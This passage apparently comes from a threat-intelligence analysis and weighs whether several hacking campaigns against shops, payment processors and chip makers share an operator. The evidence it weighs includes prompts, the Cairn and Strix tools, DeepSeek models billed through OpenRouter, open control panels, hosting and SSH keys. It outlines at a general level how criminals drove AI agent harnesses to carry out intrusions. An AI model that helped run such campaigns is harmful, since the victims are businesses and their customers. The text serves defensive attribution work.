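The dates are ambiguous too. Gambit's report came out three days before the October campaign began. The same operator might have started again with new servers because the old ones were being blocked. But other criminals could also have learned from the report that Cairn worked and downloaded it the same day. Three days seems a short time for a newcomer to compile and test a list of more than a thousand shops, though an automated check could do it, and the October hacker may already have had the list.

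The methods also differed. The Gambit operator typed 1,951 prompts, used Strix to find weaknesses before using Cairn, and ran much of the rest through Hermes. The October hacker gave Cairn a short template and let it do nearly everything. This difference doesn't rule out a single hacker, because someone who had typed nearly 2,000 prompts might well want to automate the next campaign.

The open panels are harder to explain if the Gambit operator and the October hacker were the same person. Researchers had just obtained the files on the Gambit operator's staging server because it was open to the internet. The operator would have had good reason to put a password on the next set of machines, yet the October hacker left 14 panels open. Still, criminals repeat their mistakes, and the operator may not have read Gambit's report by then.

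SOCRadar's operator resembles the Gambit operator more closely in method. Both used Strix and then, apparently, Cairn, and both ran DeepSeek models that they paid for through OpenRouter. But Gambit had publicly described this combination two months earlier, so a careful reader could have copied it. The November operator also attacked the companies that handle shops' payments, not the shops.

The October hacker was probably not one of the attackers in Unit 42's case. The October hacker stole from shops, while the attackers in Unit 42's case spied on chip companies. They also supplied far more of their own research and gave their copy of Cairn a pack of attack instructions that the public version lacks. A picture in Zorz's article shows a login page on their copy, whereas the October hacker's panels were open to anyone. The login page fits Fagerland's guess that state hackers would know how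 to secure their dashboards. This evidence isn't conclusive, because some hackers both steal and spy, and the same person can run a private copy for one job and open copies for another.

EconoTimes' October article suggests that the card thief and the exchange robber on NorForge's other panels gave their instructions in English. If so, they are just as unlikely to be the October hacker, though the language is again only a clue.

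The hosting companies are weak evidence for or against a link between the cases, because anyone can quickly rent from several. The October hacker seemed to prefer Cgi Global Limited, the attackers in Unit 42's case used a server in Hong Kong, and SOCRadar's operator rented from the American company Vultr.

Server addresses and SSH keys could help show whether the cases are linked. SOCRadar has published the addresses of two servers used by the operator in its case and the fingerprints of two SSH keys, according to ThreatRoundup. An SSH key is a file used instead of a password to log in to a server, and two strangers would not normally have the same one. Gambit has the files from the staging server in its case, and Fagerland has what he saved from the panels, so either could search for the same keys and addresses. A match would be much stronger evidence of a link than a shared language or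 harness. The lack of a match would mean less, because an operator can make a new key in a few seconds.

OpenRouter billed the operators in both the Gambit campaign and SOCRadar's case, so its payment records might show whether the same customer paid. Those records would not help with the October hacker unless that person also used OpenRouter, which nobody has reported.
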